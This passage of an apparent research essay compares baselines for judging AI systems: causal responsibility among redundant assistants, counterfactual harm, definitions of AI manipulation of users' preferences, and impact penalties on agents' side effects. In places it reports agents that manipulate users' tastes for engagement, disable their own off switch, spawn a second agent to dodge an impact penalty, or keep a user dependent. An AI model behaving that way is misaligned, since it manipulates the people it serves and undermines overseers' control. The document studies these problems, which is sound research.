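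Philosophers distinguish two cases of this kind. In overdetermination, several causes operate at once and each would have been enough alone, as when Noor asks all five assistants and all five give her the advice. In preemption, one cause operates and so prevents a backup from operating. For example, Noor takes assistant A's advice and doesn't ask B, but she would have gotten the same advice from B if A had been down. Under the but-for test used in courts, an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so none of the assistants counts as a cause in either case.

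The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test in the 1980s to deal with such cases. An act is a cause if it is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions that actually held. A's advice, Noor's trust in AI and an open polling station are together enough to produce her vote, but the other two conditions alone are not. So A's advice is a cause, and when all five assistants advise her, the same reasoning applies to each.

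The test is harder to apply in the preemption case. B's readiness to answer and Noor's determination to ask someone also seem enough to guarantee the vote, even though B never communicated with her. Wright excludes B by requiring that the set of conditions describe a causal process that ran to completion. This gives the right answer, but applying it requires already knowing which process ran.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offer a more formal account of actual causation. They describe a situation with equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. An act is an actual cause if changing it would change the outcome while certain other variables stay fixed. In the preemption case, let A equal 1 if assistant A gives the advice and 0 if it doesn't, and define B the same way for assistant B. Noor votes against the mayor if either equals 1 and for the mayor otherwise, and B equals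 1 exactly when A equals 0. In fact, A equals 1 and B equals 0. Setting A to 0 changes B to 1, so Noor still votes against the mayor. But if we set A to 0 and keep B at its actual value of 0, Noor votes for the mayor, so A's advice is an actual cause.

Different versions of the theory treat overdetermination differently. The earlier versions let us imagine the other four assistants silent, so each assistant's advice is a cause. Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so the cause is the advice of all five together, and each assistant's advice is part of it.

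A yes-or-no verdict does not show how much each assistant contributed. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts we must change before the outcome depends on this one. With five assistants advising Noor, we have to silence four before her vote depends on the fifth, so each has a degree of 1/5. In the preemption case, we only keep B as it was, which changes no facts, so k is 0 and A's degree is 1.

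The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, also gives each assistant one fifth of the credit, but for a different reason. To calculate it, we add the five assistants to Noor's world one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. The first changes her vote and the other four change nothing. Each assistant comes first in a fifth of all possible orders, so its average credit is one fifth.

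The two measures give different results if Noor needs the same advice from at least two assistants. We then have to silence only three of the others to make her vote depend on a given assistant, so each assistant's degree of responsibility is 1/4, and the five degrees add up to more than 1. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, so each assistant still gets 1/5.

| Method | All five advise her | Only A advises her, four in reserve | Information needed |
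|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one assistant | No effect for any | No effect for any | What she would do without that assistant |
| NESS test | Each is a cause | Only A is a cause | Which sets of conditions are sufficient, and which process ran to completion |
| Halpern–Pearl | Each is a cause or part of one | Only A is a cause | Equations for how every assistant and Noor would respond, and what actually happened |
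| Degree of responsibility | 1/5 each | 1 for A, 0 for the rest | The same, plus the fewest changes that make her vote depend on each |
| Shapley value | 1/5 each | 1/5 each | How she would vote with each of the 32 possible sets of assistants |

In the preemption case, the Shapley value gives A and the four silent assistants equal credit, because it depends only on what each possible set of assistants would have done. That may be reasonable for studying how much the market as a whole depends on each product, but it is a strange way to decide which company owes Noor an explanation.

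### Harm compared with a default

Redundancy also causes trouble for definitions of harm. Richens and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as the standard treatment or no advice. If U measures how well things go for the person, the harm is

E[max(0, U under the default − U in fact)],

where the average takes account of everything known about what actually happened. The max keeps benefits to some people from cancelling losses to others.

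Suppose that 50 out of 100 people would file a correct tax return without help, and that either of two AI tools would raise that number to 80. Tool P corrects 30 people's mistakes and misleads nobody. Tool Q corrects 40 people's mistakes but misleads 10 people who would have filed correctly. The average benefit is the same, even though Q harms 10 people.

Removing one system can hide a harm it caused if another system would have caused the same harm, a problem called preemption. Suppose assistant A gives Noor false tax advice that costs her $500, and assistant B would have given her the same advice if A had stayed silent. Comparing A's advice with its silence implies that A did her no harm, because she would have lost $500 either way. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern reject this result and define harm through actual causation. Under their definition, an act harms someone when it actually causes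 an outcome that is worse than a default level of well-being and worse than the outcome an alternative act would have led to. They would say A's advice harmed Noor because it actually caused her loss.

*Counterfactual harm* gives a counterexample in reply. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and a shooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had rescued him, a different shooter would have killed him. But that other shooter did not in fact fire, and if we hold that fact fixed, the rescue would have saved the soldier. The Beckers, Chockler and Halpern definition therefore seems to count the officer's decision as a harm, although the soldier would have died either way. Richens and colleagues think it more natural to say that the officer failed to benefit him.

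Each side has a convincing example, but the two examples have nearly the same causal structure. In both, a backup would have produced the same bad outcome. If A harmed Noor and the officer did not harm the soldier, the reason must lie partly outside the causal model, perhaps in the difference between telling someone a falsehood and failing to help them. For a regulator deciding whether withdrawing A alone would protect Noor, the right figure for A's effect is still zero.

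### When the records fit more than one answer

Most of these methods require knowing what each person and system would have done in situations that never arose. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for several agents that act in turn, such as an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might have led to a better outcome only because the clinician would have overridden it. Judging the AI therefore requires separating out the part of its effect that comes from the clinician's response.

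*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses a related simulation to examine a case where the clinician followed the AI's recommendation and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at one particular step, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. About 46% of the override's effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 54% from changes in the patient's condition. The paper then uses the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI.

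Records of treatments and outcomes alone are not enough to calculate such numbers. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every causal model with the same causal graph and the same distribution of observed data. The counterfactual effects in these studies are generally not identifiable, and neither is the harm done by the two tax tools. For either tool, even a perfect randomized experiment would show 50 correct returns out of 100 without it and 80 with it. Of the 20 people who file incorrect returns with the tool, anywhere from 0 to 20 could have filed correct ones without it.

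Triantafyllou and colleagues get a definite answer by adding assumptions, including one called noise monotonicity. Roughly, it requires that unobserved factors that make a good outcome more likely under one action never make it less likely under another. No record of observed behaviour in their setting could refute this assumption. In simple yes-or-no cases, it implies that an action that raises the overall success rate turns nobody's success into failure. Felton calls a similar assumption, that social media improves no one's mental health, "exceedingly strong". Under noise monotonicity, the calculated harm would be zero for both tax tools, even though one of them misled 10 people.

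## Definitions of manipulation that rely on natural preference change

Judging whether an AI has made someone's preferences worse is harder than judging whether it has made their tax return worse, because a return is correct or incorrect whatever the taxpayer thinks of it. If a feed turns someone into a devoted viewer of true-crime videos, she may well be pleased with the feed afterwards, but only because it changed her tastes. Researchers who want to define manipulation, or at least detect it, therefore need to judge the system by preferences other than the ones it produced.

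A person's preferences before she used the system are an obvious baseline, but preferences also change without the system's influence. If every change counted as suspicious, a teenager's normal maturing would be attributed to her feed. A system that aims to satisfy someone's initial preferences may also keep them from changing. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

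Serving people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. Derek, another character in the paper, longs to be a poet, although the life would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition talks him into becoming a poet, and he comes to dislike being one.

Several researchers have therefore replaced the starting point with natural preference change, which is how a person's preferences would have changed without the system being judged. Charlie's natural path includes any doubts he would have developed on his own, so a chatbot that follows this path has no reason to suppress them.

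### A random feed in place of no feed

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a number that a company could estimate before it launches a new recommender. The paper represents a user's taste at time t as a vector uₜ and an item's features as a vector x, and defines the user's engagement with the item as the dot product uₜ·x. The experiments use two-dimensional vectors of length one, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between taste and item. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

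At each step the recommender presents a selection of items. The user picks one, usually something close to her taste, and then her taste shifts a little towards what she expects the feed to offer next. A company sees the selections and the choices but not the tastes. It can train a neural network to estimate the tastes from what it sees, and check each estimate by using it to predict the user's next choice. This requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. The company can then use the trained network to simulate how users' tastes would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

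Carroll and colleagues decide which preference changes are worrying by listing some "safe shifts" that they broadly trust and measuring how far other changes depart from them. They say natural change would ideally be what happened to a person who could take in all available content and fully control how her preferences developed. Nobody can do that, so they substitute a recommender that picks content at random, which at least does not steer anyone. They describe it as an approximation to having no recommender.

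Let xₜ be the item the user picks under the recommender being judged, uₜ her taste under that recommender, and nₜ the taste she would have had at the same time under the random one. The distance between the two paths is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·nₜ].

D compares how much she likes what she picks with how much her natural self would have liked it. Suppose a recommender has moved her taste to 270° and she picks an item at 270°, but under random selections her taste would be 80°. Her engagement with the item is 1 and her natural self's would be cos 190° = −0.98, so this step adds 1.98 to D. If her taste and the item were both at 100°, the step would add only 0.06.

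D is not an ordinary distance, though. If she picked an item at 175°, halfway between 80° and 270°, both selves would like it equally and the step would add nothing to D, even though her taste had moved by more than 90°. D is negative if the other self would have liked her choices more than she does.

Carroll and colleagues also calculate D with her initial taste u₀ in place of nₜ. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement leaves a third of

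Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ + xₜ·u₀ + xₜ·nₜ],

so a recommender trained with these penalties tries to choose items that would please the user as she is, as she was at the start and as she would naturally have become.

### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues used only simulated users in their experiments, because checking their method required knowing the users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people. The simulated users start with tastes around 130° and tend to drift towards either 80° or 270°. Their choices are more predictable near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. When the recommender selects at random, most users drift towards 80° instead.

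The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories, each a record of ten steps of interaction, to train and test the network that guesses tastes. For their main comparison, they trained recommenders directly on the simulated users, without the network. Some recommenders considered only the user's next choice, while others used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximize the total over the whole trajectory. The table shows totals averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

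| Choices judged by | Next choice only, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Next choice only, penalized | Reinforcement learning, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's actual tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Her initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Her natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

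Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement by driving users towards 270°. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Some increase was to be expected, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. The row for natural tastes is more informative. Without the penalty, users chose things that they would on balance have disliked if their tastes had changed naturally, while with it they chose things they would have enjoyed.

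When the researchers instead trained the recommenders on the network's simulated users, as a company would have to, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network's estimate for the unpenalized recommender was too high, at 7.17, but its estimates still ranked the two correctly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which shifting preferences would increase the reward in reinforcement learning, and that real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways.

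The random recommender also moves the simulated users, by about 50°, and these movements count as natural only because the researchers chose random selection as the baseline. The result also depends on the available content, which covers every direction equally in the simulation. On a real platform, people may have posted much of the content because an earlier recommender rewarded it, so a random selection would still carry some of that recommender's influence.

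Carroll and colleagues also point out that earlier recommenders on a real platform may already have shifted users' tastes to extremes, which a forecast starting from today would miss. They propose estimating what each user's tastes were when she joined, then simulating how they would have changed under a different recommender. In their tests, this was generally somewhat less accurate than their other estimates. The simulation also starts only when she joined the platform, and other platforms may have changed her tastes before then.

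### Influence as a departure from inaction

A random feed has no obvious equivalent for chatbots, tutors or agents. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses a more general baseline, the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. (A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses what to do.)

The paper's framework is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model for reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. In the dynamic version, the reward function belongs to a person and can change, partly because of what the AI does. Let θₜ be the person's cognitive state at time t, which includes whatever affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. A policy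 π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction),

where H is the number of steps. In other words, the system influences her if the possible paths of her reward function, or their probabilities, differ from what they would be if the system did nothing.

Influence in this sense is much broader than manipulation, because any difference counts, however small, welcome or accidental. An objective creates an incentive to influence a person if every optimal policy for that objective influences them.

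The paper's main example is Bob, who is not a conspiracy theorist but could become one. Each day an AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Ordinary Bob values a day of conspiracy content at −100 and a day without it at 10. If the system shows him the content, by the next day he is a believer, who values a day of it at 100 and a day without it at −100. If the system does nothing, he becomes ordinary Bob again.

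Showing Bob conspiracy theories for three days scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if we score each day by his preferences on that day. Doing nothing scores 30. A system that maximizes this total therefore turns him into a believer, even though he didn't want that at the start. A system that maximized only the current day's score would leave the ordinary Bob alone. But this doesn't solve the problem in general, because clickbait can please people today and erode their trust in the feed later.

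Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases, three of which rely on inaction.

The natural-shifts objective scores each action by the reward function the person would probably have had at that moment if the system had done nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(action at t).

This works well for Bob. He would have stayed ordinary, so three days of conspiracies score −300 and doing nothing scores 30. It fails for Derek, who would naturally have kept his ambition, so the assistant still talks him into becoming a poet. Using it also means giving up on helping people improve beyond what they would have managed without the system.

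The constrained objective maximizes day-by-day satisfaction but allows only policies under which the person's reward function changes exactly as it would if the AI did nothing. This rules out influence by definition, but it also rules out most useful behaviour. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

Unambiguous desirability allows influence that every version of the person would accept. A policy passes if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The full objective, ParetoUD, also requires that no other passing policy be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so an AI system may encourage either career.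 Bob's two versions disagree about conspiracies, so only inaction passes.

Carroll and colleagues also show why no formula of this kind can fully separate bad influence from good. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want to work out now, but a nudge from an AI personal trainer would get her to, and she would be glad once she had started. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, with the same states, actions and rewards. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let a feed convert Bob. Whatever justifies treating the two cases differently is missing from the model, so an objective that depends only on the model must treat them alike.

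Carroll and colleagues concede that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, but they defend assuming that one exists because the assumption helps in analysing how AI systems would behave. They note that earlier papers, including the one from 2022, have tried approximations such as random or newest-first feeds. They also say that designers should be especially cautious about influence wherever inaction is hard to define.

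This is a good defence of the theory. We can learn from Bob's case that maximizing day-by-day satisfaction is risky, even if we don't know what inaction would mean for a real product. But deciding whether a particular product influenced a particular person requires an actual baseline, and advice to be cautious does not provide one. The paper's clickbait example illustrates the difficulty. The system must show either news or clickbait, and the paper treats news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it by default. The paper calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary", and a feed ranked by votes is itself a recommender.

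### Taking away the reason to influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, accept that a system may change people but try to remove its incentive to do so. They call parts of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what outcome we want there and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the system to value only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate parts.

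The method scores an action a by

U(a, Z_d),

where U is the total reward and Z_d is the course that the delicate part would have taken under a default action d. The system gets credit for the other effects of a, but its score is calculated as if the person's beliefs had followed their default course.

Suppose a feed earns one point per click. Today it can show Bob a conspiracy video, which gets 3 clicks, or the news, which gets 4. Tomorrow it will show him a mixture of both, whichever he saw today. He will click 4 times on the mixture if he saw the news, and 10 times if he saw the video, because the video will have made him a believer. An ordinary objective gives the conspiracy video 3 + 10 = 13 points and the news 4 + 4 = 8, so the feed shows the video. With news as the default action, the path-specific objective gives the video only 3 + 4 = 7, because it calculates tomorrow's clicks as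 if Bob had seen the news. The news still gets 8, so the feed shows the news.

If the conspiracy video got 6 clicks today, the feed would show it and Bob would become a believer as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate part to be stable, meaning that influence nobody is aiming for is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but not under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions, but they say nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable. Carroll and colleagues argue that many real settings do not appear to be stable, so their definition also counts accidental influence.

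Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. To calculate Bob's score over a month, a designer must therefore assume a causal model of how his beliefs develop, in addition to choosing a default action.

### A reference policy for each setting

In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want and that designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose several limits on a system's behaviour, which they call meta-preferences. One of them, bounded influence, restricts how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from where a chosen reference policy π₀ would have taken them.

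If E_π[θₜ] is the person's expected preference state at time t under the system's policy π, the divergence is

Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where d is some measure of distance. The sum of Δₜ over time must stay within a budget B, and no single Δₜ may reach a limit δ.

The main difference from the earlier proposals is that π₀ does not have to be inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. It makes little sense to judge a maths tutor against a pupil who learns nothing. With a human tutor as the baseline, an AI tutor would not use up its budget merely by teaching as much as a person would.

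A weakness of the formula is that it compares only expected states. A system that was equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right could therefore have zero divergence from a reference that left her in the centre. The 2024 definition would count this as influence because it compares whole probability distributions.

Kanwal and Tran also criticize unambiguous desirability because inaction always satisfies it, so they expect it would often lead to a recommendation to do nothing. Taylor's case shows that the full objective can rule out inaction when every version of the person prefers something else. But such agreement may be rare, so Kanwal and Tran's practical worry seems right. Their own proposal avoids automatic inaction by letting others choose the reference policy, the measure of distance and the limits, but designers could reach opposite verdicts on the same product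 by choosing different references. The proposal is also a sketch of a framework, without experiments.

### When another system has already reached Bob

In the original conspiracy case, Bob goes back to being ordinary if the AI system does nothing. The following example, which is not from Carroll and colleagues, changes that assumption.

Bob is already a believer, because a video app shows him conspiracies every day. His AI assistant can either leave him to the app or help him by persuading him to close it and going through the evidence with him. A day of help makes him ordinary by the next day, and further help keeps him that way. If the assistant does nothing, the app keeps him a believer. The believer and the ordinary Bob each value days with and without conspiracies as before.

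The assistant is the system being judged, so Bob's natural path is whatever happens when the assistant does nothing. This means the influenced path is now the natural one. The table compares the two options over three days.

| | Leave Bob to the app | Help him out |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's state on days 1, 2 and 3 | Believer, believer, believer | Believer, ordinary, ordinary |
| Does the assistant influence him? | No | Yes |
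| Natural-shifts score | 300 | −300 |
| Constrained objective | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Unambiguous desirability | Passes, because it is inaction | Fails, because the believer objects |
| Days of divergence, with inaction as the reference policy | 0 | 2 |

All of these tests favour leaving Bob to the app. Unambiguous desirability, which protected the ordinary Bob in the original case by giving him a veto over becoming a believer, here gives the believer a veto over being helped. Even the day-by-day objective, which uses no baseline, scores leaving him there higher, by 300 to −80. If the assistant also sent him conspiracies, his path would be the same as under inaction, so that would not count as influence either. Each AI system would keep Bob a believer without the other, just as any of the assistants would have given Noor the same advice.

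The path-specific method does somewhat better. If the default action were to do nothing, the assistant would calculate its score as if Bob remained a believer, so it could gain nothing by changing his mind. But if its reward depended on accurate answers, it would still answer his questions accurately, and he might stop believing the conspiracies as a side effect.

The definition correctly counts the assistant's help to Bob as influence, because it changes what he believes and wants. The problem is treating the natural path as the legitimate one, which a penalty for departing from it does. Carroll and colleagues do not claim that all influence is bad, and they point out that influence is the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when people's preferences already reflect harm, such as discrimination,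 addiction or violence. Bob's case seems to be another example.

This case is realistic. Anyone who uses both a feed and a chatbot is in a similar position, and the usual way to judge the chatbot's influence is to hold the feed fixed.

### Deleting all AI from the baseline

One apparent remedy is to compare Bob with how he would have been without any AI. Suppose he would have been ordinary on all three days. He differs from this baseline on all three days if he is left to the app, but only on the first day, when he was already a believer, if the assistant helps him. The comparison therefore favors the helpful assistant, which is the right result.

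But the measure no longer isolates the assistant's effect. An assistant that does nothing is now held responsible for three days of divergence, all caused by the app. One correction is to calculate how much the assistant changes Bob's distance from his AI-free self. Helping reduces the distance from three days to one, so the assistant gets credit for two days. This correction needs one baseline without any AI, to establish where Bob ought to be, and another with the app but not the assistant, to establish what the assistant contributed.

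The AI-free baseline is also much harder to establish, as it was for the vote in Dana's town. The example assumes that Bob would have been ordinary, but a real Bob might have found the same theories through a cousin or a radio programme. The method from 2022 can't determine whether he would have, because its network learns from records of people using recommenders. A designer could test the existing baseline by switching the assistant off for some users, but mostly couldn't test the AI-free baseline that would replace it.

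Even perfect knowledge of what Bob would be like without AI would not always help. Suppose Bob grew up among conspiracy theorists, and two years ago a chatbot talked him out of their beliefs by showing him good evidence. Without AI he would still hold those beliefs, so a feed that drew him back in would be judged favorably for returning him to the baseline. Or suppose he got his beliefs from a radio host. Removing all AI would leave the host's influence in place, so an assistant that helped Bob give up the beliefs would again be moving him away from his natural path.

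A more selective baseline would leave out the video app and the radio host but keep the helpful chatbot. This gives the right answer in every version of the story, but only because someone has already decided which influences on Bob were legitimate. That decision cannot come from the baseline, though it might rest on how each influence persuaded him, such as by evidence or deception.

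## Penalties on an AI's side effects

Baselines cause similar trouble when an AI system changes objects instead of beliefs. A robot that has to carry a box across a room will knock over a vase on the shortest path if its reward depends only on speed. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything else the robot should leave alone. An impact regularizer replaces the list with a general penalty for changing the world relative to a baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes this as a rough approximation to what people want. It makes some sense because people have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves.

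Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task when the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, d is the distance between the resulting state and a baseline state s′, and the weight β sets the size of the penalty for that distance. Walking round a vase takes only a little longer, so a modest penalty is enough to make a robot take the detour. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette has to outweigh the penalty. The designer needs a β large enough that the robot avoids the vase but small enough that it still makes the omelette.

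### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to a goal square, which it can reach just as fast without touching the dish. The customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change from the starting state. The agent therefore pushes the dish off the belt before the customer gets it, which researchers call interference.

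The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline creates a different problem when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so after the agent has saved it and collected the reward, the intact vase is a deviation that the agent is penalized for at every further step. To avoid the penalty, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's own actions to get back to the baseline.

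The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the agent has taken a vase off a conveyor belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But comparing only the next step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts, one with the action and one without it. In both, the agent does nothing afterward, and the penalty depends on how the forecasts differ.

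| Baseline | Compares the present with | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes the customer's sushi away | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | In most versions, saves the vase and then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

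The experiments used simple learning agents in tiny grid worlds. Krakovna and colleagues scored the agents from 0, for the behaviour they wanted to prevent, to 1, for the best possible behaviour. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. A penalty with the wrong baseline could lower either score to 0, so in these cases the penalty caused the bad behaviour.

### Measuring the distance

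The penalty also needs a definition of distance. One simple measure depends on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It treats breaking one vase like breaking a hundred, because the agent can't undo either. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

d = average over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

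R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already in state s, and gets smaller the more steps the agent needs to get there from x. If the agent pushes a box into a corner, it can never get the box out. That puts many states out of reach, so the penalty is larger than for pushing the box along an open floor.

Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a list of goals. It averages how much the agent's best achievable score on each goal has changed, up or down. Counting gains as well as losses can matter for safety. In an experiment with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses in reachability or attainable utility disabled their own off switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone. But penalizing gains can discourage improvements that people would welcome.

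Both measures depend on what the agent can achieve rather than what people can achieve. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews another weakness. If the penalty discourages an agent from becoming more powerful, the agent may be able to avoid it by creating a second agent, whose abilities the penalty does not measure.

### When doing nothing is dangerous or unclear

Inaction baselines are supposed to represent safe behaviour. Doing nothing is plausibly safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The stepwise inaction baseline has this problem at every moment of the drive, and the initial inaction baseline has it if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Krakovna and colleagues had earlier noted that if doing nothing would crash the car, the agent is not penalised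 for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but admit that such a default is hard to define for every task.

Some researchers define inaction as never switching the AI on, and others as leaving it on while it always chooses a "do nothing" action. Lindner and colleagues note that these differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For example, a chatbot on Dana's phone that never replies may still keep her from calling her brother if she expects the chatbot to answer.

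People sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline with forecasts, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. The initial inaction baseline gives it a reason to close the door, but also to put the other vase back on its conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to let the agent undo the side effects of its methods but not the consequences of finishing its task. This is easiest when the task has a clear end point.

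In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather. A precise enough forecast would show a large impact for every action, so the agent would do nothing. If the designer lowers β until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact histories, though they believed nobody had yet turned this idea into a working method. They also warn that lowering β in steps can take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Even much newer agents can get stuck doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training with a penalty and no task reward reduced success to zero in every run.

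Despite these problems, researchers still use the stepwise baseline. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, consider the same three baselines and choose the stepwise one because it doesn't penalize inaction or penalize the same action repeatedly. Their grid world comes from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In one version, a vat with a person trapped inside stands between the agent and its goal. Without a penalty, the agent freed the person in 98.7% of late training episodes, but only because smashing the vat was a shortcut. With the side-effect penalty, which gives an agent a reason to stay close to inaction but no reason to rescue anybody, the figure fell to 0.3%. It rose to 99.8% after the researchers added a separate reward for improving the trapped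 person's situation.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses an even simpler reference, an imaginary action that leaves the world as it is. This is convenient for proofs, but if the world is changing anyway, the penalty will include some changes the agent didn't cause.

Some recent papers let designers choose another baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm relative to a stated reference action or an existing policy. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents, allows a contract to specify what counts as doing nothing. This makes the parties' meaning clear but doesn't ensure that their choice is safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the baseline is how well an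 agent would do if it always left the decision to a human. That baseline gets worse if the human has forgotten how to do the job.

### A person who has come to rely on the assistant

Suppose Lena answers complaints for an insurance company. She writes 12 good letters a day with an AI assistant, and would write 10 if she had never used AI. After a year of relying on the assistant, she is out of practice and would write only 6 if the assistance stopped today. Let the distance be the difference in letters per day.

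The assistant's measured impact is 12 − 10 = 2 under initial inaction and 12 − 6 = 6 under stepwise inaction. If an equally good assistant would replace it, the impact is 12 − 12 = 0 under either baseline, because Lena would have used the other assistant from the beginning (initial inaction) or would switch to it today (stepwise inaction). The table compares three things the assistant could do now under each baseline.

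| What the assistant does | Letters per day | Distance from initial inaction (10) | Distance from stepwise inaction (6) | Distance if another assistant would step in (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps fully | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Helps less | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Stops today | 6, or 12 if another steps in | 4 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that minimized its distance from initial inaction would make its help worse until Lena wrote only 10 letters a day. She would then write as many as if she had never used AI, but she could still write only 6 alone. This is another case of offsetting. It may also hurt people who have adapted to the change, an objection Naiff and Goel raise to undoing changes made long ago. For example, Lena's employer may have taken on more customers because she writes 12 letters a day.

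An assistant that minimized its distance from the stepwise inaction baseline would suddenly stop helping. Lena would lose half her output, and the assistant would receive no penalty, because stopping counts as doing nothing under that baseline. A large enough reward for helping would keep the assistant going, but sudden withdrawal would still not count as harmful.

If another assistant would take over if this one stopped helping Lena, the penalty can give this one a reason to keep her dependent. Suppose it could retrain her to write 10 letters a day without help. It would be penalized because she would write 2 fewer letters than in the baseline, while continuing to help her fully would incur no penalty. A starting-state baseline creates the same incentive for an updated assistant that the company installs after her year of reliance, because by then the starting state is 12 letters a day with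 help.

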